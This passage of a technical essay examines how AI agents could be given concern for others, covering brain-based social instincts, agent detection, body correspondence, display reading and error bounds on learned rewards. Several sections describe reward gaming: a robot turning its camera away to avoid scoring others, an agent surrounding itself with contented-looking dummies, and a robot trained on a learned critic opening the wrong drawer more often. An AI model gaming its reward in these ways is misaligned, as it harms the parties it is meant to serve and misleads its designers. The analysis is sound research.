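Byrnes's own account of human concern begins with how the brain detects other people. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and an older part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which has largely innate wiring and issues rewards. The older part can't represent a concept such as "my friend Zoe", but it has crude detectors for faces, voices, a human gait and so on. Byrnes proposes that these detectors switch on a shared signal, "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species).

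On its own, this would work only for people the agent can see. The proposal therefore adds a predictor that learns which thoughts tend to accompany the signal and can later switch the signal on by itself. A letter from Zoe, or a memory of her, is then enough to trigger the signal.

The predictor solves the cookie problem because it sits upstream of the reward signal. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains this with a spider. Evolution can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa. If the brain generalised only in its values, downstream of the reward signal, the hidden spider would seem bad for a while because it resembles the visible one. But no punishment would come, so the brain would learn that hidden spiders are fine, and a person could feel better about a spider by closing their eyes. If the detector itself generalises, upstream of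 the reward, the thought of the hidden spider triggers real punishment and the fear stays accurate.

Joe's cookie works the same way. If thinking of Joe turns on the signal, and the signal makes Joe's pleasure give the agent a reward of 2, then the agent predicts 2 and receives 2. The prediction error is zero, so the agent doesn't unlearn the response.

In Byrnes's sketch, once the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations and treats whatever feelings the thought of Zoe produces as hers. A second setting, running from friend to enemy, determines whether her pleasure is rewarding or painful. A third, bodily arousal, scales the result by how much seems to be at stake. In the terms used for the walkway robot, the friend-or-enemy setting determines the sign of the weight $w$ and arousal determines its size.

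Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls the specific circuit for compassion and spite speculative. No experiment has yet located the signal in the brain. But the argument about where generalisation has to happen doesn't depend on the anatomy, and it applies to any agent that keeps learning from its rewards.

### Missed parties and imagined ones

A trigger can miss. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which people fail to respond to someone who is suffering:

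1. They aren't thinking about the person.
2. They are thinking about the person, but in a way that doesn't set off the trigger. They may see a deformity and not a face, or regard the person as an automaton.
3. They see the person as an enemy, so the suffering feels good.
4. They see the person as unimportant, which weakens the response without removing it.
5. They believe the person is doing well when the person isn't.

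Only the first two mistakes are failures to notice someone. The agent notices an enemy but gives them a weight with the wrong sign, notices an unimportant person but gives them too little weight, and in the fifth case misreads the situation. Better detection therefore won't correct how the agent treats an enemy, and increasing a weight only helps someone the agent has already detected.

All five can also be self-serving. A person who feels sympathy finds another's suffering unpleasant, and can end that feeling by helping or by looking away. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people look at suffering at all, and suggests they do so because they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, because anxiety pulls their attention back, and because they are drawn to other people anyway.

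A machine with a proxy could also score higher by looking away. Suppose the walkway robot scores only the machines in its camera's view, judges them by its reward model alone, and can turn the camera without penalty. Shoving past while looking at the other machine is worth $0.81 - w$, and waiting is worth 0.729. Shoving past while looking at the wall is worth 0.81 whatever the weight $w$, so no weight will make this robot wait. If it also judges the other machine by its value function, watching that machine move on safely brings a reward. Waiting while looking is then worth $0.729 + 0.9w$, so a weight above 0.09 makes it the best option. Bussmann and colleagues' program scored the other party even when it was out of view. This removes the advantage of looking away, but it requires a simulator that tracks everyone's position.

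False positives have some of the same causes in reverse. A teddy bear has a face, so it can set off a trigger that a disfigured person does not. Byrnes also counts Blake Lemoine's attempt to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot, as a false positive. The likely cause was LaMDA's fluent talk of feelings, the reverse of the fifth item on the list. A nagging worry that insects are suffering on a huge scale may hold a person's attention until they form a story that fits it, whether or not the story is true. Byrnes takes no position on whether insects are sentient. People may also give more concern than is warranted to anything they regard as a friend or as important.

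Mistaking objects for others uses up effort that could have gone to real parties. People seem to have little incentive to make this mistake, since few seek out cheerful-looking objects to share their joy. The incentive could be stronger in a machine, because an agent rewarded for every party that looks contented would gain by surrounding itself with dummies that look contented.

### Likeness or cues

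In 2022 a reader raised a concern with Byrnes about building human social instincts into AI. People care a great deal about other people, less about apes, even less about other mammals, which they farm by the billion, and hardly at all about microbes. The reader suggested that the instinct might amount to "be nice to others in proportion to how similar to yourself they are", in which case an AI with that instinct would be nice to other AIs.

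Byrnes doubted that likeness to the agent determines what it treats as an other. Dogs can be friendly to humans and to goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs. People are fond of elephants because of their faces and the way they move, and the brainstem's face detector seems to respond to little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. An engineer could choose other cues. Byrnes thought it would be straightforward to use an ordinary image classifier as the trigger and make an AI that finds cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

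Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed adults from European countries pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, including humans, plants and a fungus. About half of the 2,347 people in the final sample picked the organism in each pair whose feelings they thought they could better understand, and the others picked the one whose life they would save. A species' score was the share of its pairings in which people chose it.

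Empathy scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.12. They fell steadily the longer ago a species' ancestors split from ours, but stopped falling beyond roughly 610 million years. Compassion scores followed much the same pattern, and their correlation with empathy scores was 0.87. So the reader was right about the trend, which Millidge's argument also predicts.

The exceptions help identify the cause. Sea squirts are more closely related to us than beetles are, but they have no visible head or front end, and people rated them about as low as plants. People rated starfish and their relatives, and bivalves such as scallops, no higher. Miralles and colleagues conclude that people respond to outward features that remind them of a human body, which closer relatives tend to have more of. Some compassion scores also differed from the empathy scores. The oak scored far higher than other plants, and the tick scored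 lowest of all, so people's knowledge and dislikes evidently affected which organisms they would save.

This favours Byrnes only slightly, because people who see only photographs have little to go on except visible cues, and the cues that worked were mostly likenesses to humans. A cleaner test would vary the cue while holding kinship roughly fixed. A study described in the review *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* comes close. People saw unaltered pictures of young birds and reptiles. They found the young of species that need parental care more babyish than the young of species that manage alone, and were keener to interact with them. *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025) reports that people also often feel more compassion for octopuses, bees and fish after learning about their intelligence, cooperation or parental care.

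An experiment on rats separates likeness to oneself from familiarity much more sharply. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) shut one rat in a restrainer that opened only from outside and left another rat free in the same arena for an hour a day, for about twelve days. The free rats were all of the Sprague-Dawley strain, while the trapped strangers were either Sprague-Dawleys or black-and-white Long-Evans rats.

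| Free rat's earlier company | Trapped stranger | Free rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Own strain | Own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Own strain | Other strain | 4 of 16 |
| Two weeks with one rat of the other strain | Other strain | 8 of 12 |
| Other strain from birth | Own strain | 1 of 8 |
| Other strain from birth | Other strain | 5 of 8 |

The last two rows show that the apparent preference for one's own kind in the first two isn't innate. Sprague-Dawley rats that had grown up among the other strain helped that strain and ignored strangers of their own. The groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others. Later work is mixed. According to the review *In search of prosociality in rodents*, four of seven studies found that strain or familiarity made a difference. In one of those four, adolescent rats treated outsiders as well as they treated their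 own group, but adults did not.

Millidge could reply that the response depends on closeness in the rat's internal code, and that a rat that has never seen its own strain may not code strangers of that strain as similar to itself. This is a fair defence, but it changes the prediction, because closeness would then depend on whom an agent has lived with. A designer could no longer tell whether one party will respond to another just from knowing that they have the same body.

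If the trigger is a set of cues, an AI's concern need not fade as others become less like it, and the reader's worry is much weaker. In the same exchange, Byrnes also mentioned the worries that adult social feelings might need long practice with real people, which is slow and expensive, and that it might not be possible to copy compassion without also copying envy. Choosing the cues is also difficult. The proxy was appealing partly because it didn't require a list of harms, but a trigger built on a classifier requires a list of parties, and the AI would have no concern for anyone left off it.

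### Finding agents by predicting them

One way to avoid the list is to let the agent find others by itself. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) use the observer's own workings to detect other agents. The observer treats part of a scene as an agent if it can predict how that part will change by supposing that something like itself is choosing the moves.

They start with an agent trained on a game of its own. It has an encoder that turns what it sees into an internal state $s$, a transition model $q$ that predicts the next state for each action $a$, and a Q-network that values the results. The observing system begins as a copy of this agent, and a penalty keeps its networks close to the originals. It then watches a different game, with no labels to tell it which object is an agent or what actions anyone is taking. At each moment it works out how the supposed agent would value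 each possible action, turns those values into probabilities $P(a_i)$, and combines the predictions:

$$p^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, A) = \sum_i P(a_i)\, q'(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_i)$$

Here $A$ is the assumption that an agent is present, and the dash marks the observer's adjusted copy of the transition model. Training reduces the gap between this prediction and what happens next. A further penalty pushes the system to assign high probability to particular actions rather than spread it over all of them.

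The test took place on a 15-by-15 grid. The original agent had learned to collect three pieces of food, gaining 1 for each and losing 0.01 per step. The observer then watched an expert play another game, where the only reward was 1 for reaching the lower-left edge, while a decoy wandered the same grid at random. Kuhn and colleagues tested what the observer had learned by having it play the edge game with the values it had inferred. After 35 episodes, its average performance over five runs was far better than a random walk's and close to the expert's, so it had evidently learned from the expert rather than the decoy.

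This result is encouraging because the observer had to revise its estimate of the other's goal, from food to an edge, while keeping its model of how actions work. It is unclear how much the borrowed dynamics contributed, because Kuhn and colleagues report no comparison with an observer that started from random weights. It is also hard for any system to learn a policy from a random walker.

Using such a detector to decide whose welfare counts raises a bigger difficulty. It finds things that pursue goals in a way the observer can reproduce. The cat in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment moved at random, so the detector would probably have classed it with the decoy. Parties in the worst trouble also often have the fewest actions to observe. The hungry Partner in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task could only wait, and the person trapped in a vat could not move.

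It is also unknown whether self-simulation works for parties unlike the agent. Kuhn and colleagues say they have not tested how performance degrades as the observer and its target differ more in architecture or task structure. They chose the original agent by hand because it was structurally similar to the expert. The two had the same network design and moved on the same kind of grid, and the observer could see the whole grid. The test also did not include a second real agent or an agent whose behaviour changed over time.

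*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a program that detects agents by their boundaries, without using the observer as a template. It groups variables that carry information about one another, then checks whether each group's inner variables interact with the rest of the world only through identifiable inputs and outputs. In principle this could find agents quite unlike the observer, but it needs a lot of data and some access to their internals, which would be hard to get for a human or a mouse. In Zarncke's simulations, the program also miscounted, soon merging agents that interacted or shared resources. It would also treat a field of solar panels as a single agent because they all respond to the sun in the same way, although nothing in the field can fare well or badly.

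## Reading a different body from a different viewpoint

After the robot picks out the mouse as a party, it still has to map the mouse's situation. To do this, it has to turn a camera image of a mouse beside a puddle into the input the robot would get if it were beside the puddle itself.

In Bussmann and colleagues' cat game, the mapping is little more than relabelling. The robot's input is a list of 25 numbers, one for each square of the 5-by-5 area around it, with 1 for the robot, −1 for the cat and 0 for bare floor. To put the robot in the cat's place, the program exchanges the two labels and redraws the 25 squares around the robot's new position. The robot could have received any input this produces, because the robot and the cat are each represented by a single number on a square.

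A real robot's input may also include its wheel speed, and nothing about a mouse determines what value to enter for that. A programmer could enter zero for a mouse that is sitting still, but then the robot would judge a mouse frozen in fear the way it judges a parked robot.

### The correspondence problem

Imitation researchers met this difficulty much earlier. In *Like Me?*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001) explain that any imitator must find a suitable mapping, possibly only a partial one, between its own body and the body it copies. They call this the correspondence problem.

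When a person raises their left arm, someone copying them from the opposite side could raise the left arm too, or the right arm, as a mirror image would. When two bodies are less alike, there are more possible mappings and more body parts with no counterpart. *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, a later paper by Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, discusses Louis Herman's experiments with dolphins that copied human trainers. The dolphins used their pectoral fins to copy waving forearms and raised their tails to copy raised legs. A robot without legs may copy a person's arm movements well, but its mapping doesn't cover the person's legs.

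The formal version starts with the imitator's possible states $X$ and the other party's possible states $Y$. A correspondence consists of two relations. One, $\Phi$, pairs states of the two parties, and the other, $\Psi$, pairs sequences of their actions. Together they must satisfy

$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and } \ (a,b)\in\Psi \;\Rightarrow\; (x\cdot a,\; y\cdot b)\in\Phi$$

where $x\cdot a$ is the state that results from carrying out the actions $a$ in state $x$. In words, corresponding actions from corresponding states must lead to corresponding states. On the walkway, a designer could pair "robot on A" with "walking machine on A", and one roll forward with four steps. As long as four steps cover exactly one square, the condition holds all the way to the charger.

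Many correspondences pass this test, so Nehaniv and Dautenhahn add a measure of mismatch between the copy and the original, and look for the correspondence that keeps it small. The choice of measure matters a lot. In one set of simulations with chess pieces as agents, a knight or a bishop had to copy a queen's zigzag using only its own moves. How well a piece did depended on whether the measure covered the whole route or only the final square.

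A simulation-based empathy proxy needs a further condition, which imitation does not:

$$(x,y)\in\Phi \;\Rightarrow\; R(x)\approx W(y)$$

Here $R$ is the agent's own reward function and $W(y)$ is how well the other party actually fares in state $y$. A pairing of states can meet the condition for imitation without meeting this one. Herman's dolphins also copied underwater somersaults, and pairing a trainer under water with a dolphin under water makes sense for that purpose. The same pairing fails as a guide to welfare within a few minutes, when the trainer urgently needs air and the dolphin does not.

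An imitation researcher can compare the copy with the original and measure the difference. To do the same for welfare, a designer would already have to know $W$, which the proxy is supposed to estimate. So a correspondence can be excellent by every behavioural measure and still be the wrong one for estimating welfare.

### The same body with a narrower view

A much smaller change than the one from wheels to legs can disrupt part of the method. In a separate test, Mohamed and colleagues cut each agent's window in Clean Up from 47 by 47 squares, which covers the whole map, to 15 by 15. One agent might now see the river bank and two peers, while another sees mostly water and waste. The agents still received each peer's own view, so they didn't have to map one body onto another. The test changed only whether the judging agent had experienced anything like the view it was judging.

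Mohamed and colleagues retuned every learner for the small window and trained it for longer. The correlation between estimated and true rewards stayed between 0.98 and 0.99, about as high as with the full view. But the inequality-averse agents with estimates and look-ahead gathered no apples, whereas under the full view they had gathered 1,353 and shared them almost evenly.

| Learner in Clean Up, 15-by-15 window, no memory | Apples gathered |
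|---|---|
| Inequality-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 0 |
| The same weights without the look-ahead | 111 |
| Inequality-averse, true rewards | 573 |
| Inequality-averse, true rewards and look-ahead | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | about 1,280 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | about 1,900 |

The fourth row is the most informative because its agents knew exactly what their peers had earned, and adding the look-ahead still ended the harvest. The fault therefore lies in the look-ahead, not in the estimated rewards. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction because the 573 comes from settings chosen for that learner alone. Removing the look-ahead helped only a little, probably because the agents went back to judging a peer by its lack of recent apples, even when it had been cleaning.

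The reward model probably held up better than the value function because an agent eats an apple at the centre of its own window, so a few squares are enough to recognise the event. The value of a position depends on much more, such as waste elsewhere in the river and apples growing out of sight. The value function has to estimate these from the scenery that usually accompanied them in the judging agent's own history. When the estimate is wrong for a peer, an agent that dislikes being ahead sees a gap that doesn't exist and stops eating to close it.

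The scoring of present events therefore carried over to unfamiliar views, but the forecast of a peer's future did not. The benevolent agents in the fifth row complicate this a little, because their policy update also applies the value function to their peers' views, and they gathered as many apples as they had with the full view. However, their update uses the change in value between consecutive observations, whereas the look-ahead uses the value itself. Suppose the value function overrates by 5 everything that a peer beside the river sees. The look-ahead includes the whole error, scaled in the same way as the value. In the policy update, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is only 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 per step, and Mohamed and colleagues standardise these scores, which removes any constant part. Social preference could also explain the difference between the two groups, since benevolent agents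 never compare themselves with anyone, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Both groups did better with memory, which let their networks carry information over from earlier steps. The inequality-averse agents with the look-ahead recovered to about 400 apples, and the benevolent ones rose to 1,725. In Commons Harvest, the game with the beam, the benevolent agents with the small window and no memory gathered 646 apples, compared with 187 for plain PPO, while the inequality-averse agents with the look-ahead did no better than plain PPO.

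The forecast could also go wrong if the other party has a different body, because a value function depends on what its owner's body can do. If a kerb between squares A and B of the walkway is too high for wheels, the robot can never get from A to the charger, so it learns a value of 0 for A. A walking machine that wants the charger just as much can step over the kerb, so its value for A is still 0.81. The robot's reward function would score every one of the walking machine's steps correctly, whether it fell off the side or reached the charger. But the robot's value function would rate the machine as stuck at A, and a robot that cared enough might interrupt the climb to carry the machine to a square the robot values more.

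### Learning to read a display

A robot normally couldn't get a peer's complete observation, and hunger or pain may not show up in it anyway. But it can see how the other party looks and behaves. Yoshida and Man took a step towards using such outward cues with the experiment in which the Possessor, the agent with access to food, infers its Partner's energy from an outward display.

Each agent has an encoder, a small neural network that turns its energy level into five numbers that anyone can see, as a face might show hunger. The encoder's weights are random, never change, and are identical in both agents. While the Possessor learns to act, it also trains a second network, the self-decoder, to run the process backwards. It has plenty of examples, because it knows its own energy and can see its own display. Training makes the average of

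$$\left(\text{dec}(v_{\text{self}}) - s_{\text{self}}\right)^2$$

as small as possible, where $v$ is the display and $s$ the energy level. The Possessor then applies the same decoder to the Partner's display, takes the result as the Partner's energy, and works out the Partner's drive from it.

Yoshida and Man also ran agents with a decoder that kept its random starting weights, to test whether training the decoder mattered. The table shows how many steps both agents stayed alive in the corridor task, where the Possessor must fetch food and carry it to the Partner. Each figure is an average over 20 runs with a 95% confidence interval. Some Possessors received the Partner's raw display as an input to their decisions, and others received the decoded energy. The coupling is the same as before, except that it uses the Partner's estimated drive.

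| What the Possessor has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Raw display, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and raw display | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Without the coupling, the Partner seems to have eaten almost nothing. Energy falls by 0.003 per step and an episode ends when it reaches −1, so a Partner that starts at the set point of 0 and never eats lasts 333 steps. With the coupling and some view of the Partner, training the decoder more than doubled survival. With the coupling alone, the intervals overlap, so the benefit of training is less clear.

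Surprisingly, even a random decoder helped. Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation, but they suspect the effect is related to energy being continuous in this task, since it did not appear in the simpler food-sharing game. The random networks may have had little built-in offset. The output of such a decoder gets larger as energy moves away from zero in either direction. The drive is the square of that output, so it would still be smallest near the set point, and a Possessor that tried to reduce it would feed the Partner at roughly the right times.

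Yoshida and Man justify the identical encoders by the similarity of animals within a species, and they did not test a Partner with a different encoder. Their result therefore shows that an agent can learn to read a display that works just like its own.

### A display with a different zero

A simple calculation shows what could happen with a different encoder. If the display is a single number and the helper's is $v = 2s$, its decoder learns to halve its input. The helper's partner has the display $v = 2s + 1$, but both have a set point of 0 and a drive of $s^2$.

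| Partner's energy | Display | Energy the helper reads | Estimated drive | True drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

At −0.5 the partner is hungry, but the helper sees it as content. A portion of food adds 0.1. If the helper passes one now, the partner's estimated drive rises from 0 to 0.01, and with the scaling constant of 100 and the coupling weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man used, the helper loses 0.5 in reward. With a correct decoder it would have gained 100 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 4.5. Feeding increases the helper's reward only when the partner falls below about −0.55, so the helper keeps its partner at around −0.5 indefinitely. It does this because its reward depends on the partner's estimated drive, and a larger coupling weight would make it hold the partner there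 more firmly.

The mistake would be hard to detect. The decoder makes no errors on the helper's own displays, and the helper has often produced a display of 0 itself, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag it. Survival time, the measure in the table of trained and untrained decoders, wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because a partner at −0.5 stays alive. If the display were $v = 2s + 2$, however, the helper would aim for −1, where the episode ends.

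Other differences between encoders do less harm. If the partner is less expressive, with $v = s$, the helper underestimates its drive by a factor of four but still aims for the right set point, which has the same effect as a smaller coupling weight. Even a reversed display, $v = -2s$, would cause no trouble in this case, because a surplus of energy and an equal deficit produce the same drive. A shifted zero is the dangerous case, and it occurs in real bodies, such as a dolphin's, whose mouth is shaped like a smile whatever state the dolphin is in.

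### Learning correspondences from video

Machines can learn some correspondences from data. In third-person imitation learning, which Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever proposed in 2017, a learner watches a demonstration from outside and has to produce the behaviour from its own viewpoint. Bussmann and colleagues suggested a related idea for empathy, which was to give the agent a small reward for visiting situations like those in which it had imagined itself in the other's place, so that it would experience them first-hand. This might well fix a look-ahead that fails on unfamiliar views. It would do less for an unfamiliar body, because a wheeled robot that stands where the mouse stood still has wheels.

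Robotics researchers have since begun training robots on very large collections of human video. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (*EgoScale*, 2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the position of the wrist and 20 other points on each hand, then converted the hand's pose into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints, within that hand's physical limits. People designed this conversion, and the rest of the training relies on it. The robot learned tasks such as sorting cards and drawing liquid into a syringe, with up to 100 robot demonstrations of each. Average task completion, with credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 after 20,000.

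Scale alone was not always enough. For two new tasks, Zheng and colleagues gave the robot one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each object. It succeeded in 88% of attempts at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing bottles, but only with extra training on people and robots doing similar things in matching scenes, recorded with the same kind of camera. This stage used about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, and models without it failed. When the stage also included some data from a second robot, with a shorter arm and only three fingers per hand, the human video raised that robot's success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both of its tasks.

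Zheng and colleagues also faced the missing wheel speed problem, in reverse. Their model receives joint positions from the robot but not from a person in a video. They used a learned placeholder for the missing positions, which works because the model only has to predict movements. A placeholder would not help if a reward function depended on the missing quantity.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a movement transfer from human video to robots. It tested two kinds of model, one that predicts only actions and one that also predicts how the scene will look. The robot data stayed fixed while the human video increased from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. On a real two-handed robot, the error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by 20.2% for one model and 18.8% for the other, but the errors for wrist rotation and for the fingers did not fall consistently.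 In a simulated kitchen, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. These gains amount to 13 or 14 more successes in 240 trials, so they may be partly due to chance.

The correspondence was thus easiest to learn for arm movements that carry the hand from one place to another, where the two bodies are most alike. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated finger positions hid some of the benefit, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments once they touch an object. Zheng and colleagues did get useful finger movements from human video, using roughly ten times as much of it and joint angles instead of fingertip positions, so more data and a better conversion can narrow the gap.

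None of this implies that parties who share skills also share welfare. Both groups measure whether the robot does the task or predicts the movement, which cameras can record, but cameras can't record how the movement felt. A robot that has learned from human video how to lift a pan can map its grip very accurately onto a person's. But if its metal fingers tolerate heat, a hot handle scores 0 in its reward history, and the robot will use the same mapping to assign a 0 to the person it hands the pan to.

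Better transfer of skills might even make this harder to notice. With more human video in training, the action-only model of Yuan and colleagues represented images of humans and robots more similarly. They attribute this to training that favours shared motion over the appearance of a particular body. This similarity helps with control, but in a proxy it could remove details that should change the score, such as skin in place of metal.

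Yuan and colleagues cite a more hopeful finding by Kareer and colleagues (2025), that human video helps a model more if the model has first trained on diverse robot data. Similarly, an agent that had received rewards and taken damage in many bodies might learn how the harm from a puddle or a fall depends on the body. But designers can only collect such rewards in bodies they can build or simulate, and the programmer of a simulated mouse would have to decide what the mouse feels.

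## When the other party wants different things

Even if a perfect mapping put the robot in the mouse's position, the robot would still score that position by its own rewards. The score is right only if the same events reward both equally, as in the main games of Mohamed and colleagues.

If the other party's step doesn't show the rewarded event, the reward model can only learn an average. For example, if a peer gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the two cases look the same, the model will estimate 5 every time. For a benevolent agent, which only adds rewards up, these errors cancel out on average. But an agent that dislikes inequality and earns a steady 5 itself would see no gap, although the true gap is always 5.

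### Goal gap and model error

When the robot's reward model $f_i$ scores another party's step $x$, it actually scores the robot's own version of that step, $m(x)$. If $R_i$ is the robot's true reward function and $r_j$ is the other party's, the error is

$$f_i(m(x)) - r_j(x) = \underbrace{R_i(m(x)) - r_j(x)}_{\text{goal gap}} + \underbrace{f_i(m(x)) - R_i(m(x))}_{\text{model error}}$$

The goal gap is the difference between the reward the robot would get in that situation and the reward the other party gets. The model error is the robot's mistake about its own reward, and this mistake tends to be largest in situations the robot has never been in.

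The goal gap and the model error can partly cancel. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 whenever it is out in the rain, but this has happened only once, so its model still predicts −0.4. A duck in the same rain gets 0.5. The goal gap is −1.5 and the model error is +0.6, so the robot underrates the duck's reward by 0.9. After a few more showers, the model correctly predicts −1 for the robot, but the robot now underrates the duck's reward by 1.5, so learning more about its own rewards has made its estimate of the duck's reward less accurate.

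More data does help with random mistakes. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses a basic learning method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. It proves that random reward errors that average zero make learning noisier but don't bias its direction. A systematic error that favours some actions over others does bias it, and averaging over more runs doesn't remove the bias. The error from a goal gap is usually systematic.

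### What a small error can cost

Suppose the designer wants the robot to maximise its own return plus $w$ times the other party's, $U(\pi) = V_{\text{self}}(\pi) + w V_{\text{other}}(\pi)$. The robot instead maximises $\hat{U}$, which is the same sum with the estimated reward in place of the other's actual one. If the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ per step, then for any single policy the discounted errors add up to at most

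$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

so $U$ and $\hat{U}$ differ by at most $B = w\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This is the reward part of the simulation lemma, a standard result about learning from an imperfect model.

Optimising can double the damage, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show in a general form. The truly best policy $\pi^*$ may look worse than it is by $B$, while the policy the robot picks, $\hat{\pi}$, may look better than it is by $B$:

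$$U(\pi^*) \le \hat{U}(\pi^*) + B \le \hat{U}(\hat{\pi}) + B \le U(\hat{\pi}) + 2B$$

The robot therefore loses at most $2w\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With an error of 0.1 per step, a weight of 0.5 and a discount of 0.99, that comes to 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 units. For comparison, a party that earns 1 on every step forever has a return of 100. If the robot's own return is the same under both policies, the whole loss comes from the other party's return, which at a weight of 0.5 falls by up to 20 units.

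A loss this large is possible even in a very simple case. Suppose the robot chooses on every step between two ways of treating the other party, which are really worth 0.6 and 0.4 to that party. If the robot rates both at 0.5, each estimate is off by only 0.1, but the robot may pick the worse option every time. The other party then loses 0.2 per step, which adds up to 20. If the robot instead overrated both options by 0.1, it would still pick the better one and the other party would lose nothing, because errors cause a loss only when they change how the options rank.

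The loss is usually much smaller than the bound. Timor and colleagues tested a related bound, without the doubling, in 525 simulated set-ups where both the reward and the physics were slightly wrong, and it held in all of them. In the median case it overstated the actual error by a factor of about 29 in one group of set-ups and about 286 in the other, but in the worst cases it was almost exact. However, these tests evaluated given policies, and a policy that a robot has optimised against the wrong reward is more likely to end up near the worst case.

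### Why optimisation finds the mistakes

A robot that picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before optimisation, the system produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, so average quality is about 0.74. The reward looks sensible because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. A system that maximises the reward always produces the third output, and quality falls to 0.4.

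Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found something similar in a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained it against Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's performance from camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures in which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training against Robometer to 24.2% after it.

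The usual checks would have missed this. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but against wrong-drawer failures alone the figure was about 54%, close to a coin toss. Most failures in the data were runs in which the robot achieved very little, and those are easy to mark down. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ when training penalises straying from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

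$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Here $y$ is an outcome, $r$ is its score, and a smaller $\tau$ means stronger optimisation. An outcome becomes more common if it outscores the outcomes it competes with, whether or not it is a success. This rule predicted which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would lead the robot to stack the wrong block more often after training. In that arrangement, the error rate rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it did not rise.

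A simulation-based empathy proxy is also a learned reward, so it could score a cat pressed against a wall socket highly for the wrong reason, as Luo and colleagues' reward did with the wrong drawer. They repaired their reward by scoring the images again with the other drawers digitally put back. That works because the instruction specifies the right drawer, whereas no instruction lists what the cat wants.

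Some errors do not get worse in this way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that under policy-gradient training, which moves a policy in small steps towards what has scored well, errors about outcomes that the initial policy rarely produces hardly matter. Such a learner might never find the rare third output in the example. Underrating a mediocre outcome can even help, by keeping the learner from getting stuck on it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which more optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful if very large errors are common enough relative to large differences in the true goal. Much therefore depends on whether the robot can bring about a situation that it badly overrates for someone else.

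### A party with other abilities

If the robot also uses its own value function, a difference in abilities adds another error. The robot on the walkway underrated a machine that could step over a kerb, but it can also overrate a party less capable than itself.

Suppose a sheltered ledge gives a reward of 1 per step to anyone who stands on it. The robot never slips, so with a discount of 0.99 the ledge is worth 100 to it. A mouse gets the same reward but has a 1% chance of slipping off for good on each step, so the ledge is worth $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99) \approx 50$ to it. If the robot assumes the ledge is worth as much to the mouse as to itself, it overestimates the mouse's value by a factor of about two, even though it has the reward right.

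This is close to the worst case that Lobel and Parr constructed to show that their bound can't be improved. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound limits the error here to about 50, while the original simulation lemma allows 99. Their proof depends only on where a party ends up next, so it also covers a mouse that leaves the ledge because it wants to be elsewhere.

Acting on a wrong value function can make things worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives Singh and Yee's bound on the loss. An agent that always takes the best-looking action according to values that are off by up to $\varepsilon$ can lose as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 198 times the error at a discount of 0.99. The bound is too pessimistic to be much use as a forecast, but it is a reason to be wary of using look-ahead for parties whose abilities the robot doesn't share.

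### Apples worth twice as much

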